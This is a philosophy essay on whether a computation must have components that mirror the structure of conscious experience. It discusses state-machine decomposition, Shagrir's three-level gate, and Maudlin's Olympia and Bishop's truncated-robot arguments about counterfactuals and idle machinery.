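The states of a monadic machine have no components, but its transitions may still divide into simpler ones. Engineers look for such divisions because, when they build a machine from two-valued memory elements, they must give each state a code, and the choice of code affects how much wiring the machine needs. In *Algebraic Structure Theory of Sequential Machines*, Hartmanis and Stearns (1966) developed a general method for finding these divisions. We sort the states into groups so that, for each input, all the states in a group lead to the same group. The groups are then the states of a smaller machine that runs on its own. If two such sortings together distinguish every state, the two smaller machines can run side by side and do everything the original does.

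The eight-state machine divides in this way, through two sortings of its states. The first puts S1 to S4 in one group and S5 to S8 in the other. The second has the groups {S1, S8}, {S3, S5}, {S4, S6} and {S2, S7}. If we restore the colours, the first sorting groups states by their majority colour, and the second groups them by the position of the odd patch out, if there is one. The majority colour never changes, and the odd patch moves one place on every 1. We can find both sortings from the arrows alone, so the monadic machine has some structure.

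These two components differ from the three patches we started with. The colour of patch 1 doesn't give a sorting of the required kind, because patch 1 is red in both S1 and S2, but after a 1 it stays red from S1 and turns green from S2. The three patches depend on one another, whereas the majority colour and the odd position never interact. So by one natural standard, the arrows are better described by dividing the system into majority colour and odd position, though that division isn't obvious from the display.

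Suppose we describe the machine's eight states using three two-valued components. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign the eight lists of colours to the eight states. Many of these differ only in the order of the components (6 ways) or in which value of each component we call red (8 ways), so there are 40,320 ÷ 48 = 840 essentially different labellings. All of them describe the same monadic machine, and in most of them the component rules are complicated.

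We might prefer labellings with simple rules, say those in which each component's next value after a 1 depends on only one component. This leaves 6 of the 840. We can rearrange the states in 36 ways without changing any arrow, because we can turn each of the two loops by zero, one or two places, swap the loops or not, and swap S1 with S8 or not (3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36). Applying these rearrangements to the patch labelling produces every labelling that qualifies. The 36 results fall into groups of six that differ only in the order or naming of the components, so there are 36 ÷ 6 = 6 distinct labellings.

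One of the other five labellings is the patch labelling with S1 and S8 swapped. Its first component is the colour of patch 1, or the opposite colour if all three patches match. This is a bizarre feature to track, but the three rules are exactly as simple as before. So the arrows greatly narrow down the possible components, but they don't determine that the components are the patches.

The display does pick them out, because only one of the 840 labellings makes the colour shown at each patch depend on a single component. But this assumes that the output already comes in three parts. It also helps little when a person sees three patches and does nothing, unless we count some stage of their brain activity as the output. Chalmers allows a CSA to have no inputs or outputs, partly so that it can describe the mind of someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed.

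The other way to single out a labelling is to look at the physical parts. In the engineer's device, three cells can vary separately, and their voltages follow the patch labelling. Mallah adds that once the parts are independent, the way they influence one another can give them an arrangement. The cells would form a ring in whatever order they lay on a bench, because each copies the one before it. But renaming a row of cells as a grid wouldn't make it a grid.

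Finding components in the transitions alone is also too easy if we may add extra states. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in *Algebraic Theory of Machines. I* (1965) that a chain of elementary machines can simulate any finite machine. This doesn't mean every finite machine already contains such a chain.

### Two automata in one machine

Requiring components rules out Putnam's rock, but a system with components can still implement more than one computation. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir describes a gate with two inputs and three voltage levels. It emits a high voltage (over 5 volts) if both inputs are high, a low one (under 2.5) if both are low, and a middle one otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the gate computes AND, since it emits a 1 only when both inputs are 1. If middle counts as 1 too, it computes OR. Shagrir argues that we could combine such gates into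 one system that implements two equally complex CSAs at once.

The same thing could happen with the three patches. Suppose three cells that copy one another's voltages hold high, middle and low. The display is red-green-green if only high means red, and red-red-green if middle also means red. Both readings obey the three component rules and use the same three separate parts. Shagrir describes a more dramatic version, in which one system has two minds, one experiencing a wholly red ball and the other a wholly blue one.

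Chalmers already accepted that one piece of matter can support more than one mind, as a computer might if it ran two complex AI programs at once. He suggests that a mind belongs to a system together with a CSA, not to a system alone. Shagrir thinks this makes it less plausible that computation suffices for a mind. One could reply that only the most detailed automaton counts, which for his gate is the one with three values. But then a person would not have a mind if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two, and Shagrir reasonably finds this restriction ad hoc.

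His examples show that we can't tell which colours a machine experiences, or how many subjects there are, just by finding three components in it. They don't show that experience is possible without components, since both automata have them.

### Are the components really there?

Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, makes a different criticism, that computational models in cognitive science have little or no combinatorial structure. They usually explain an ability by specifying which mathematical function a system computes. Marr's theory of edge detection, for instance, uses a function that smooths the image on the retina and helps locate sharp changes in brightness. Shimon Ullman's theory of how we see moving objects uses a function from three views of four points to the shape that fits them. Egan argues that redescribing Ullman's device as a CSA would "impose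 structure that is not really there".

Egan agrees that the human mind is very probably a complex combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), and that the neurons that compute a function may have a complicated organisation. But she argues that this neural complexity need not appear in the computational theory. Chalmers thinks a CSA description is often more illuminating than a monadic one because it shows how the parts of a system interact. That seems right if we want to know how the system works, but it doesn't make every CSA description equally faithful.

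Chalmers concedes that translating a program into a CSA can involve arbitrary decisions, such as whether writing a symbol and moving along the tape are one step or two, but he thinks little depends on them. If experience needs components that match its features, though, more may depend on how we divide a computation. Brown's objection that a machine could do everything in one step relies on this.

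### Grades of structurelessness

A computation can be structureless in three ways. Its states have no components if we specify each state by a single label. Its transitions have no components if no way of dividing the states into components gives simpler rules than any other. The machine that carries it out has no working components if it has no separate parts that correspond to components of the state and help determine what happens next. Lamps on a display don't count as working parts if they only show a state that a single dial has already determined.

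A machine can be structureless in one of these ways but not in others. The states in the table labelled S1 to S8 have no components, but the transitions divide into simpler ones. Conversely, a machine could have eight states and 40,320 inputs, one for every way of rearranging the states. We can label each state with a list of three colours, but the transitions treat all eight states alike, so no labelling gives simpler rules than any other. A computation has less structure the more of these kinds of component it lacks, and it has none only if it lacks all three.

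The eight-position dial is the awkward case for a computationalist. It has the same transitions as the three cells, and we can describe its states with the same lists of colours. It differs only in having no separate working parts. This is a computational difference only if the definition of implementation includes a requirement like Chalmers's separate regions or Mallah's two conditions. Without such a requirement, the dial carries out the three-component computation just as the cells do. Its lack of separate parts is then only a detail of how it was built, so a computationalist can't cite it as a reason to deny the dial any experience the cells have.

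## The argument that computation must mirror experience

The argument that a computation without components could never give rise to a rich experience goes as follows.

1. Some phenomenal episodes are rich: they have several features, each of which could have been different while the others stayed the same.
2. The computations that a system carries out settle which experiences it has.
3. Whatever settles a rich episode must have components and relations that correspond to the features of the episode and the relations between them.
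4. Some computations have no such components.
5. Therefore a computation without such components is not enough for a rich episode, and a system that carries out only computations of that kind never has one.

Premise 2 is computationalism. Without it, we could still conclude that a computation without components is not enough for a rich episode, but a system's rich experiences might come from its chemistry. Computationalism excludes that possibility. Chalmers defends the view by arguing that minds depend on patterns of causal organisation, which computations can specify. His argument leaves open how much organisation a given experience needs.

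Premise 4 is hard to deny in general, since anyone can write down a machine whose states are bare labels. People may still disagree about a particular device, such as the dial with eight positions. Premise 3, the mirroring requirement, is the disputed one, and a computationalist can reject it while accepting all the others.

### What supervenience allows

Computationalism does not entail the mirroring requirement, though it may seem to, because it leaves computation as the only source of the structure in experience. Supervenience requires only that experience can't differ unless the computation does, and bare labels can meet that condition.

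Imagine a counter with eight states, T1 to T8. An input of 0 leaves its state unchanged, and an input of 1 moves it up by one until it reaches T8, where it stays. The states have no components. The counter also doesn't divide into two smaller machines that run side by side, because any grouping of its states that respects the transitions either keeps every state separate or puts T7 and T8 together. Suppose a law of nature pairs each state with an experience of three patches.

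| State | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | red | red | red |
| T2 | red | red | green |
| T3 | red | green | red |
| T4 | red | green | green |
| T5 | green | red | red |
| T6 | green | red | green |
| T7 | green | green | red |
| T8 | green | green | green |

Any two systems in state T3 then have the same experience, as computationalism requires, but nothing in T3 corresponds to the green of the middle patch. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to pair the eight states with the eight experiences, and computationalism would be true under all of them.

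(The counter makes a better counterexample than the machine with states S1 to S8. S1 and S8 have exactly the same transitions, so a law that gave them different experiences would depend on their names and not on anything computational. The counter's states all differ in how many 1s it takes to reach the top.)

Anyone who finds these pairings absurd therefore needs a reason that goes beyond supervenience.

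### Why one patch can change alone

One complaint about the pairing is that it doesn't explain the structure of experience. Someone who sees red-red-green could have seen red-red-red, with only patch 3 different. If the computation has a component for each patch, and a law connects each component's value with the colour of its patch, we can explain this. Patch 3 could have changed alone because its component could have had the other value while the other two kept theirs. In the counter, the two experiences are paired with T2 and T1, and they agree at patches 1 and 2 only by coincidence.

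Components reduce the number of possible pairings from 40,320 to 48, but the choice among those 48 is arbitrary. The laws still have to specify which component goes with which patch and which of its values goes with red.

Kleiner thinks that structure-preserving maps explain much less than people suppose. We can only say that a map preserves structure if we already know the structure on both sides, so the map can't explain why experience has the structure it has. We also can't use it to work out how experience would have differed if the physical facts had been different, which most accounts of scientific explanation require. He draws a comparison with computer games, whose code defines a detailed visual scene although nothing in the code resembles the scene's structure.

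Kleiner is right about maps on their own. But the explanation of the patches also uses a law for each component, and these laws imply what the viewer would have seen if a component had taken its other value. The example of computer games doesn't support the view that a computation needs no components, because game code describes a scene object by object, with properties for each. The example only suggests that the components need not be laid out like the scene.

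Still, an unexplained coincidence counts against a theory but does not refute it. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) argues that we need basic laws to connect experience with the physical world, and accepts that such laws will always seem arbitrary at some point. A defender of the counter could say that its eight pairings are laws of this kind.

### A law for each part or a law for each whole

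Chalmers expects a finished theory of consciousness to replace lists of pairings with laws simple enough to write on a T-shirt. We have to rely heavily on simplicity to choose between theories because each of us can observe only our own experiences. Those observations don't even refute the theory that only one person is conscious, which Chalmers rejects largely because it is so arbitrary.

Consider a display in which each patch can be one of two colours. With one law for each colour at each patch, three patches need 6 laws, only slightly fewer than the 8 needed with one law for each whole display. With twenty patches, the numbers are 40 and 1,048,576, so the shorter list is clearly preferable.

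However, a law that doesn't refer to components can be a short rule instead of a list. In the counter's table, the number of steps up from T1, written in binary, gives the colors, with 0 as red and 1 as green. For example, T5 is four steps up, and four in binary is 100, so T5 goes with green-red-red. The same rule could connect the 1,048,576 states of a larger counter, which have no components, with experiences of twenty patches each.

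This law looks contrived because it splits the count into digits, which the counter never does. The Gray code, another way of writing numbers in binary, changes only one digit at each step. It would give a law about as short, under which T5 goes with green-green-red, and nothing about how the counter works favours either law. Both laws would also apply only to machines that count. Brains presumably don't see by counting, so they would need another law, whereas laws about components could cover both brains and chips. These are good reasons to prefer laws about components, but they don't show that a law about counts is impossible.

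### Systematic experience

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that this is because thoughts have parts that the mind can rearrange. Visual experience seems systematic too, since anyone who can see red to the left of green can presumably also see green to the left of red.

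Components would explain this, because a system with three components can be in all eight states if each component can take either value whatever the others are doing. But the counter doesn't need all eight states to work as a counter. If we removed T8 and let the count stop at T7, it would still work, and under the same law its owner could see every display except green-green-green.

This explanation works only if the components can vary independently. If wiring forced all three to match, the system could see only all red or all green. A machine without components could also have the full set of states for another reason, such as an engineer having worked through a complete list. The argument also concerns the range of experiences a system can have, and a system could have rich experiences even if some combinations were impossible for it. So the argument gives good evidence that human vision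 has components that recombine, but less reason to think that every rich experience needs them.

### Four strengths of the requirement

The weakest version of the mirroring requirement is covariation, which says that whenever two experiences differ, the computations that give rise to them also differ. The linguist Ray Jackendoff proposed in 1987 that every distinction in experience comes from a corresponding computational distinction, and Chalmers describes his own view as closely related. If "corresponding" means only that there is some computational difference, the counter meets this requirement.

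A stronger version requires a homomorphism from the computation to the experience, which here must preserve relations like "differs only at patch 3".

We have to restrict which relations count because, as Kleiner points out, if only one side has a structure of its own, we can always define a matching structure on the other. For example, we could call T1 and T2 "third-patch neighbours" simply because their experiences differ only at patch 3, and then the counter would pass again. To prevent this, the relations must come from components the computation already has. Under the resulting test, if an episode has *n* features, the computation must have *n* separate components, each of which, if changed alone, would change only its own feature.

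The pointer version of the three-patch machine passes this test, because changing one stored colour while the pointer is fixed changes one patch. But it has 24 states for 8 displays, so it fails the still stronger requirement of isomorphism, which pairs computational states and experiences one to one.

The strongest version identifies experience with structure. Loorits (2019) defends this view for brains in *Phenomenal Consciousness as a Structure in Our Brains*, arguing that experiences are just complex patterns in neural activity. On his view, even the redness of red, which seems to have no structure, is the structure of a vast network of unconscious associations.

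| Version | Counter | Pointer machine | Three separate cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariation | passes | passes | passes |
| Homomorphism | fails | passes | passes |
| Isomorphism | fails | fails | passes |
| Identity of structure | fails | fails | passes only if experience is nothing but structure |

If Loorits is right, some mirroring is trivial, because a structure can't differ from itself. But Chalmers thinks there is more to experience than structure, because two people's colour experiences could be inverted relative to each other while all the similarities and differences between colours stayed the same. Isomorphism can't settle this dispute, since two distinct things can share a structure, as two copies of a book do.

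In *Dynamical emergence of phenomenal consciousness*, Moyal and Edelman include a version of the requirement in their computational theory. They hold that the states and transitions underlying experience must have an intrinsic structure that matches that of the experience. They treat this as an axiom, so their theory illustrates the requirement but does not add to the case for it.

### From Müller to Chalmers

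Similar principles for the brain long predate the theory of computation. *Finding out about filling-in* (Pessoa, Thompson and Noë, 1998) quotes the physicist Ernst Mach, who claimed in 1865 that if we can analyse a mental process into several qualities, it involves just as many physical processes. This is close to requiring a component for each feature. In 1896 the psychologist Georg Elias Müller proposed five "psychophysical axioms", which set up a one-to-one correspondence between perceptual and neural states and extended it to equalities and similarities among perceptions.

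In 1929, the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler proposed what came to be known as psychoneural isomorphism, the claim that the order we experience in space is "structurally identical with a functional order" in the underlying brain processes. Vernazzani, in *Psychoneural Isomorphism*, explains that Köhler wanted to use experience to learn about the brain, which he had few means of observing. Köhler sometimes called the principle a postulate and sometimes a hypothesis that needed repeated testing. Either way, it could be a useful guide for research without being true of every possible mind.

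Chalmers's more recent principle of structural coherence makes a related claim, that the structure of consciousness mirrors the structure of awareness and vice versa. By "awareness" he means having information directly available to control a wide range of behaviour, including speech in creatures that can speak. He argues that a viewer can point to or describe each detail of the visual field, so the visual system must represent each detail somehow. He also gives the example of colour, which varies along three dimensions both in our experience and in the information that the visual system processes.

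The principle doesn't apply to every computation. If only one process in a system can use a piece of information, that information is not part of awareness, and the principle implies nothing about its structure. Even within awareness, the principle concerns what information is available, not the state that carries it. Chalmers thinks the brain may contain something like a map of the visual field, but his argument doesn't need one.

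Suppose the dial with positions S1 to S8 controls a mechanism that can report the colour of any patch on request. All three colours are available, although the dial has only one moving part. To report the colour of patch 2, the mechanism must respond in the same way to S1, S2, S3 and S6, because patch 2 is red in all four. A component for patch 2 therefore appears when the mechanism uses the information, even though the dial has none. Chalmers's principle gives a reason to expect components somewhere in the system, but not necessarily in the state that stores the scene.

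### Does a representation need the structure of what it represents?

The main objection to the mirroring requirement is that it confuses the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing that does the representing, with its content, which is what it represents. The sentence "the red patch is to the left of the green one" is about colored patches, but nothing in it is red or green. Similarly, an experience of three patches represents something with three parts, but it doesn't follow that its vehicle has three parts.

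Vision scientists have had a version of this dispute about filling-in, where people see something in a region when the stimulus for it is only in the surrounding area. Pessoa and colleagues describe a display of two rectangles that reflect the same amount of light except near their shared border, where the left one brightens and the right one darkens. People see the whole left rectangle as brighter than the right. Perhaps signals from the border spread through the visual system until the pattern of activity has the same shape as what the person sees, namely two even regions with a step between them.

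Pessoa and colleagues use the term "analytic isomorphism" for the doctrine that a good explanation of perception must identify a final stage of processing, the "bridge locus", where neural activity matches the perceived scene. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that the brain can represent a region as filled in without filling anything in. Pessoa and colleagues think he is wrong about some of the facts, because there is good evidence that neural activity does spread in the case of brightness. But they agree with him that an explanation doesn't have to find a match. In a reply to critics, *Filling-in is for finding out* (1998), they require only that each percept have some neural basis that is sufficient for it by the laws of nature, other things being equal. Van Gulick, in *Analytical isomorphism and Marilyn Monroe* (1998), finds their evidence for filling-in compelling but their rejection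 of analytic isomorphism more problematic.

Evidence that the brain fills in some regions can't show that every possible visual system must do so. But analytic isomorphism is mainly about layout in space, so rejecting it doesn't mean rejecting components. A system could store "bright" for the left rectangle in one component and "dim" for the right in another. Its activity wouldn't resemble the scene, but each component would still correspond to a feature of the experience.

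Defenders of the mirroring requirement can also reply more directly that the experience, and not only the scene, has structure. Premise 1 is about what it is like to see the patches. A sentence about red and green may be printed entirely in black, but what it is like to see red beside green has one feature for each colour.

Someone who accepts Tye's view could reject this reply. Tye holds that a person has one experience with a complex content, so the features of the experience are just features of what it presents. Premise 1 is compatible with this view, and if it is right, a single experience might have a vehicle without parts.

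A better reply is to ask how the vehicle gets its content. A sentence means what it does because people read it in a certain way. But if content determines what an experience is like, a computationalist must hold that the computation determines the content without an outside reader. T5 might present green at patch 1 because of how the rest of the system uses it. The system must then treat T5, T6, T7 and T8 alike for some purposes, so it has a component for patch 1 after all. Alternatively, a law of nature might simply pair T5 with the experience, but that brings back the pairing with all its coincidences. The objection therefore shows that the components need not be in any one state, but not that the computation as a whole can lack them.

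Vernazzani describes a later dispute that raised a similar issue. Noë and Thompson denied that what we perceive is isomorphic to its neural basis, partly because perception presents a unified world and the receptive fields of single neurons don't. Jean Petitot replied that they should have looked at the patterns formed by large populations of neurons.

### Too much structure

If mirroring also requires every component to have a counterpart in experience, brains seem to have far too much structure. Someone looking at an even expanse of red notices nothing like the millions of separate cells involved in seeing it. Philosophers call this the grain problem and often illustrate it with Wilfrid Sellars's pink ice cube, which looks pink all the way through although it consists of colourless particles. Roelofs discusses it as a special difficulty for panpsychists, who attribute consciousness to the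 smallest parts of matter. Kleiner notes that when consciousness researchers speak of an isomorphism between experience and the physical world, they mean an isomorphism with a selected part of the physical structure.

Computationalists have an advantage here because a computation already ignores most physical detail, such as the exact voltage of a cell. Moyal and Edelman likewise identify experience with a path through "macrostates", each of which groups many finer states of the system. Macrostates allow fewer distinctions than the finer states, but the remaining distinctions still belong to the system. The finer states must also be grouped so that the current macrostate can be used to predict later ones.

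But many computations have more structure than the experiences they might underlie. The pointer machine, for example, has three states for every display. A single device can also implement computations at several levels of detail. In the three-patch machine, the number of red patches never changes, so its current value perfectly predicts its future values. So we can't tell from accurate prediction alone whether the machine's experience would have three features or only one.

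One could keep the two-way match by supposing that experience has as much hidden structure as the computation, along the lines of Lee's microphenomenal structure, but we have no way to test that. It is safer to require only that each feature of experience have a corresponding component in the computation. Isomorphism is then too strong, while homomorphism allows the computation to have any amount of extra structure. But this weaker requirement no longer explains why some components affect experience and others don't.

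### Which version the arguments support

Even the homomorphism test may be too strict. The three-patch machine can also run on two components, one for the majority colour and one for the position of the odd patch out, if there is one. Red-red-green is then "majority red, odd patch 3". Changing only patch 1 to green gives green-red-green, or "majority green, odd patch 2", which changes both components. No component corresponds to patch 1, so the machine fails the test.

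But the arguments for mirroring give little reason to think that such a machine couldn't underlie an experience of three patches. A short law connects its components with the colours, namely that every patch has the majority colour except the odd one out, if there is one. Its two components can combine freely, giving all eight displays (2 × 4 = 8). We can still explain why patch 1 could have changed alone, though less directly. The counter does much worse on these points, because it has no components to combine, and the law connecting it with the colours depends on the digits of a number that the counter never splits up.

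The arguments therefore support a claim weaker than a homomorphism with a component for each feature, but stronger than covariation. If a computation determines a rich episode, it probably has several components that together determine the episode's features by a simple rule. There is no sharp line between simple rules and contrived ones, and we can't replace "probably" with "must", because a computationalist can accept a law about counters without contradiction. If we weaken premise 3 in this way, we can conclude only that a computation with no components is probably not enough for a rich episode.

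## Whether the structure must be at work or merely available

A computation might need components because of what they do during an episode, or because of what they would have done if the input had been different. The distinction hardly matters in an ordinary machine, where the same components play both roles. The three cells that pass their colours round the ring on one run, for example, would have produced other displays given different input. But philosophers have designed machines in which some parts carry out the entire run while others sit idle and would act only if the input were different. For these machines, computationalists have to choose between the two reasons.

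### The laziest machine

Maudlin asked how little a machine could do and still count as conscious on a computational theory. Suppose, as the theory implies, that running a certain program on a certain tape always gives rise to a toothache. The program is for a Turing machine, which reads a symbol from a tape, possibly changes it, moves to another place on the tape and enters a new internal state.

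Maudlin calls his first machine Klara. Its working parts can be anything, and he pictures clockwork that may have to be as large as the solar system. The tape is a row of water troughs, each storing one bit by being full or empty. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it and changes it by pouring in water or opening a drain.

We can alter this tape in two ways without affecting the computation. We can put the troughs in any order, as long as Klara has a map of the new positions. We can also give one address two locations by joining two troughs with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. Maudlin uses both methods to line up the troughs in the order Klara visits them during the toothache. If Klara returns to an address later in the run, a connected trough stands at that point in the row. The head then only moves one trough to the right at each step.

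A much simpler machine, Olympia, can then make the same changes to the water. An arm carrying a hose travels along the row of troughs. Where a trough needs emptying, the arm strikes a rod that opens the drain. Where a trough needs filling, the hose fills it. Elsewhere, a barrier turns the water aside.

On its own, the arm isn't running the program, because it would do the same things whatever the troughs contained. Maudlin therefore adds machinery to handle other tapes. Each trough gets a float, which a latch holds at the level the water should have reached by the time the arm arrives. The arm releases the latch as it passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays still. Otherwise the float rises or falls and pulls a chain, which removes a block of wood from the gears of a complete copy of Klara. The block had been holding the copy in the state Klara would be in at that step.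 The copy then takes over, and another chain stops the arm. If the steps of the run are numbered 0 to *N*, Olympia needs *N* + 2 copies, one for each step and one to continue after the last.

Maudlin counts the arm's position over a trough as the corresponding state of the program. Olympia then goes through the right states and makes the right changes whatever is on the tape, so it runs the program. But on the toothache tape, no copy of Klara moves, and only the arm, the water and the latches do anything.

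Maudlin requires the states to be physically meaningful and the transitions between them to be real activities. This rules out tricks such as calling a rock's sitting on a table from 12:00 to 12:01 one state and its sitting there for the next minute another.

We can treat the three-patch machine in the same way. Suppose it starts at red-red-green and receives the bits 1, 0, 1. Three separate cells can replay the run, each following a recording of its own patch's colours and ignoring the bits. We then add a detector for each bit and four frozen copies of the working machine.

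| Copy | Frozen in | Display at that point | What starts the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S2 | red-red-green | The first bit is 0 |
| 2 | S3 | green-red-red | The second bit is 1 |
| 3 | S3 | green-red-red | The third bit is 0 |
| 4 | S4 | red-green-red | The recordings end |

If the second bit is 1, for example, the second copy starts from green-red-red and moves the colours round to red-green-red, as the rule requires. The system also needs less idle machinery than one might expect. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings of ten bits, but a ten-bit run needs only eleven copies, because each copy can handle everything that follows an unexpected bit.

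### Bishop's truncated robot

In 2002 Mark Bishop raised a similar problem by taking machinery away. Suppose a robot's program has whatever organisation a computationalist thinks experience requires, and we know every input the robot will receive in the next few minutes. We delete, one at a time, the instructions for situations that won't arise. For example, when the three-patch machine runs on 1, 0, 1, it uses only three of the sixteen entries in its table (the one for S2 with a 1, and both entries for S3), so we can delete the other thirteen.

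The truncated robot does exactly what the original would have done on those inputs. If the two have different experiences, the experience must have changed at some deletion, even though we deleted only instructions that the robot never carried out. If they have the same experiences, a fixed sequence of states is enough for experience, and by Putnam's argument every rock goes through such sequences. Bishop thinks it absurd that rocks are conscious, so he rejects computationalism.

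Like Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons, Bishop's relies on a series of small changes that nothing in the system could register. Mallah defends requirements on what a system would have done in other circumstances, partly with a general reply to neural-replacement arguments that he calls the partial-brain argument. Suppose surgeons remove a brain bit by bit and feed the remaining neurons the signals that the missing ones would have sent. The remaining neurons fire as usual, but when none are left there is presumably no experience. So experience can disappear over a series of changes that no surviving part registers.

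This makes it harder to infer that the truncated robot has kept its experience just because nothing in it seems different. But the surgeons remove neurons that were active, whereas Bishop deletes only instructions that the robot never uses, so we still need a reason to think unused instructions matter.

### The conflict

Two principles are each plausible, but a computationalist has trouble accepting both. Under the input sensitivity requirement, a system carries out a computation only if it would have responded appropriately to other inputs. Under the activity thesis, which Maudlin calls the supervenience thesis, two systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences over that period.

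Suppose we run Olympia twice on the toothache tape. For the second run, we hang a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of every frozen copy. The metal touches nothing, but it would jam the gears if the wooden block came out. Under the input sensitivity requirement, only the first run carries out the program. Under the activity thesis, either both runs give rise to a toothache or neither does. A computationalist has to say that the first run does, so the second must too, even though Olympia isn't running the program the second time.

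Strictly speaking, supervenience allows this, because different computations could underlie the same experience. But on the second run Olympia does only what the bare arm would do, so the bare arm would have a toothache too. Maudlin thinks a computationalist who accepted this would "tear the guts out" of the idea that minds arise from complex computation. A fixed routine that ignores its input would then be enough for a toothache, and the rest of the program would be unnecessary.

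A computationalist could reply that the two runs involve different physical activity, because Olympia would have behaved differently with another tape. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine. A ball released from the same place at the same speed follows the same path every time. Removing pins it never touches changes where it would have gone after a different push, but not what happens on this path, and a physicist would explain the path in the same way. Maudlin adds that if we could count anything we liked as physical activity, even a dualist could accept the activity thesis, by counting every difference in the soul as a difference in activity.

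The extra pieces of metal exert no force on anything. They are unlike the water, which has to hold up the float when the arm releases a latch, and so exerts a force even though nothing moves. Maudlin also imagines that the chains gradually rust over many runs until they are too weak to pull out the blocks. The computationalist has to say that the toothaches stop at that point, even though the chains were slack on every run before and after it.

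Maudlin argues against the view that only the connections between possible inputs and possible states matter for consciousness, even where no causal process links the parts. His argument doesn't rule out conscious machines. For all it shows, a brain made of silicon chips or water pipes could have toothaches if its parts acted on one another in the same pattern as neurons.

### How good is the evidence for the activity thesis?

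Maudlin thinks we have fairly direct evidence for the activity thesis. Stimulating particular areas of the brain produces pains and visual experiences at the time of the stimulation, and different types of mental activity go with different types of electrical activity. He imagines a device that records the firing of every neuron. If two recordings of someone's brain matched exactly, researchers would surely infer that the person had the same experience both times. They wouldn't first check whether a connection that carried no signals had broken between the recordings, but it seems a computationalist should.

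The philosopher Michael Antony described a similar case. The pain region of Sam's brain is active, and a signal is halfway to the region that plans actions when something disables the planning region. Sam's state can no longer lead to a plan to get aspirin. A theory that defines pain by what it is disposed to cause therefore seems to imply that Sam's pain has stopped, even though the signal hasn't reached anything yet.

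These cases are persuasive, but the evidence doesn't show whether experience depends on activity alone or on activity in a brain that could have responded in other ways. When researchers stimulate or record a brain, most of its idle connections remain in place, so the results fit both views. Asking people about their experiences wouldn't help either. Speaking is a physical activity, so two people whose activity was exactly the same would give the same reports, even if their experiences differed.

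A computationalist can therefore reject the activity thesis without contradicting any observation. The more serious problem is that rejecting it weakens the case for computationalism. Chalmers argued that flipping a switch between neurons and chips couldn't change someone's experience, because the person would have no way to notice. But if the pieces of metal can end Olympia's toothache, experience can disappear without the system having any way to notice. Maudlin makes a related point about the neuron-replacement argument. If an untouched piece of metal can determine whether a system is conscious, we can hardly be confident that replacing nerve fibres with copper wires wouldn't affect consciousness.

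### Computing on some inputs only

In 1991 Eric Barnes replied to Maudlin that the input to a computation must play an active part in causing what the machine does. The water in the troughs doesn't guide Olympia's arm, so Olympia isn't really computing on the toothache tape. A computationalist therefore needn't say that Olympia has a toothache.

This reply deals with Olympia but not with every truncated machine. Suppose three cells copy one another's colours in the normal way when they receive the sequence 1, 0, 1, but jam if any bit differs. Each expected bit helps cause the next display. Yet the machine fails the input sensitivity requirement, because it wouldn't have responded appropriately to other bits.

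Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, offers an account that seems to fit such a machine. The problem, which he takes from Maudlin, is that consciousness depends on activity while computation depends on structure. His solution is a dispositional theory of implementation, on which computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out. The system needs no extraneous structure, so it can implement a program running on some possible inputs but not all. Episodes of computational activity can then correspond to potential episodes of experience.

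Salt roughly illustrates how dispositions help. A lump of salt in a sealed jar is soluble because of what it is made of, even though the jar would keep water out. Similarly, a cell can be disposed to copy its neighbour's colour even if a block elsewhere would have stopped the machine after an unexpected bit. The block then doesn't affect whether the cell is computing now, and neither do the pieces of metal in Olympia.

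In *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, Bartlett argues that Klein's attempt to rescue computationalism fails. Klein's account does seem open to the objection that it keeps the activity thesis only by widening what counts as activity. On the last step of the three-patch run, cell 2 turns green because cell 1 is green. If we replaced cell 2 with a cell that turns green at that step whatever colour cell 1 is, the voltages would change exactly as before, but the new cell would have a different disposition. If the activity is the same in both cases, the activity thesis implies that the disposition makes no difference to experience, and a replay supports experience as well as the working machine does. If the activity is different, then "activity" includes what the cell would have done in other circumstances, which Maudlin's pinball example was meant to exclude.

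This is a serious objection to the claim that Klein has kept the activity thesis as Maudlin understood it. But his account may still be an improvement, because it is easier to believe that an experience depends on the dispositions of the parts at work than on whether a piece of metal is hanging in a machine that never moves.

Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, denies that there is a conflict. She describes a machine of tanks and hoses that can multiply any two whole numbers, with the water levels representing the numbers. In the run she considers, one number in every pair happens to be zero, so the machine only empties tanks. The extra floats and tanks it needs to count as multiplying stay idle. Hardcastle argues that Maudlin's reasoning would therefore rule out any computational theory of multiplication, which she thinks is clearly wrong.

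Hardcastle's solution separates a particular calculation from the program it belongs to. Multiplying two particular numbers depends only on what the machine does at the time, but running a multiplication program also depends on what it would have done with other numbers. In the same way, having a particular conscious state depends on current activity, while being a conscious system requires the possibility of other states. Hardcastle accepts that Olympia's bare arm has phenomenal states without being a conscious system. She also says that if the wind blew some leaves into a configuration that mimicked her brain state on waking, the leaves would briefly have a phenomenal state.

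Hardcastle's distinction keeps the activity thesis, but it leaves no clear reason to require components, or any particular process between input and output, because she holds that having a phenomenal state is just exhibiting the appropriate input-output pair. The comparison with multiplication also has a weakness. When a machine outputs zero, it may not matter much whether we say that it multiplied five by zero or merely printed a zero. But if the arm has a toothache, somebody is in pain, and whether somebody is in pain can't depend just on how we describe the arm.

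Ron Chrisley has defended the role of counterfactuals against Bishop. He argues that what a machine would have done depends on how it is physically built now, so deleting an unused instruction physically changes the machine. That is true, but hanging metal between some gears also physically changes it. A computationalist who makes this argument still has to explain why some idle parts matter to an experience and others don't.

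### Parts and alternatives

Having components is different from having alternatives. A device can have a separate part for each patch without being ready for other bits, or be ready for other bits without having a part for each patch. So the mirroring requirement may not explain what is wrong with Olympia, even though the moving arm is much simpler than the program.

| | Would have responded correctly to other bits | Would have done the same whatever the bits |
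|---|---|---|
| **A separate part for each patch** | Three working cells that copy one another | Three cells that replay recordings |
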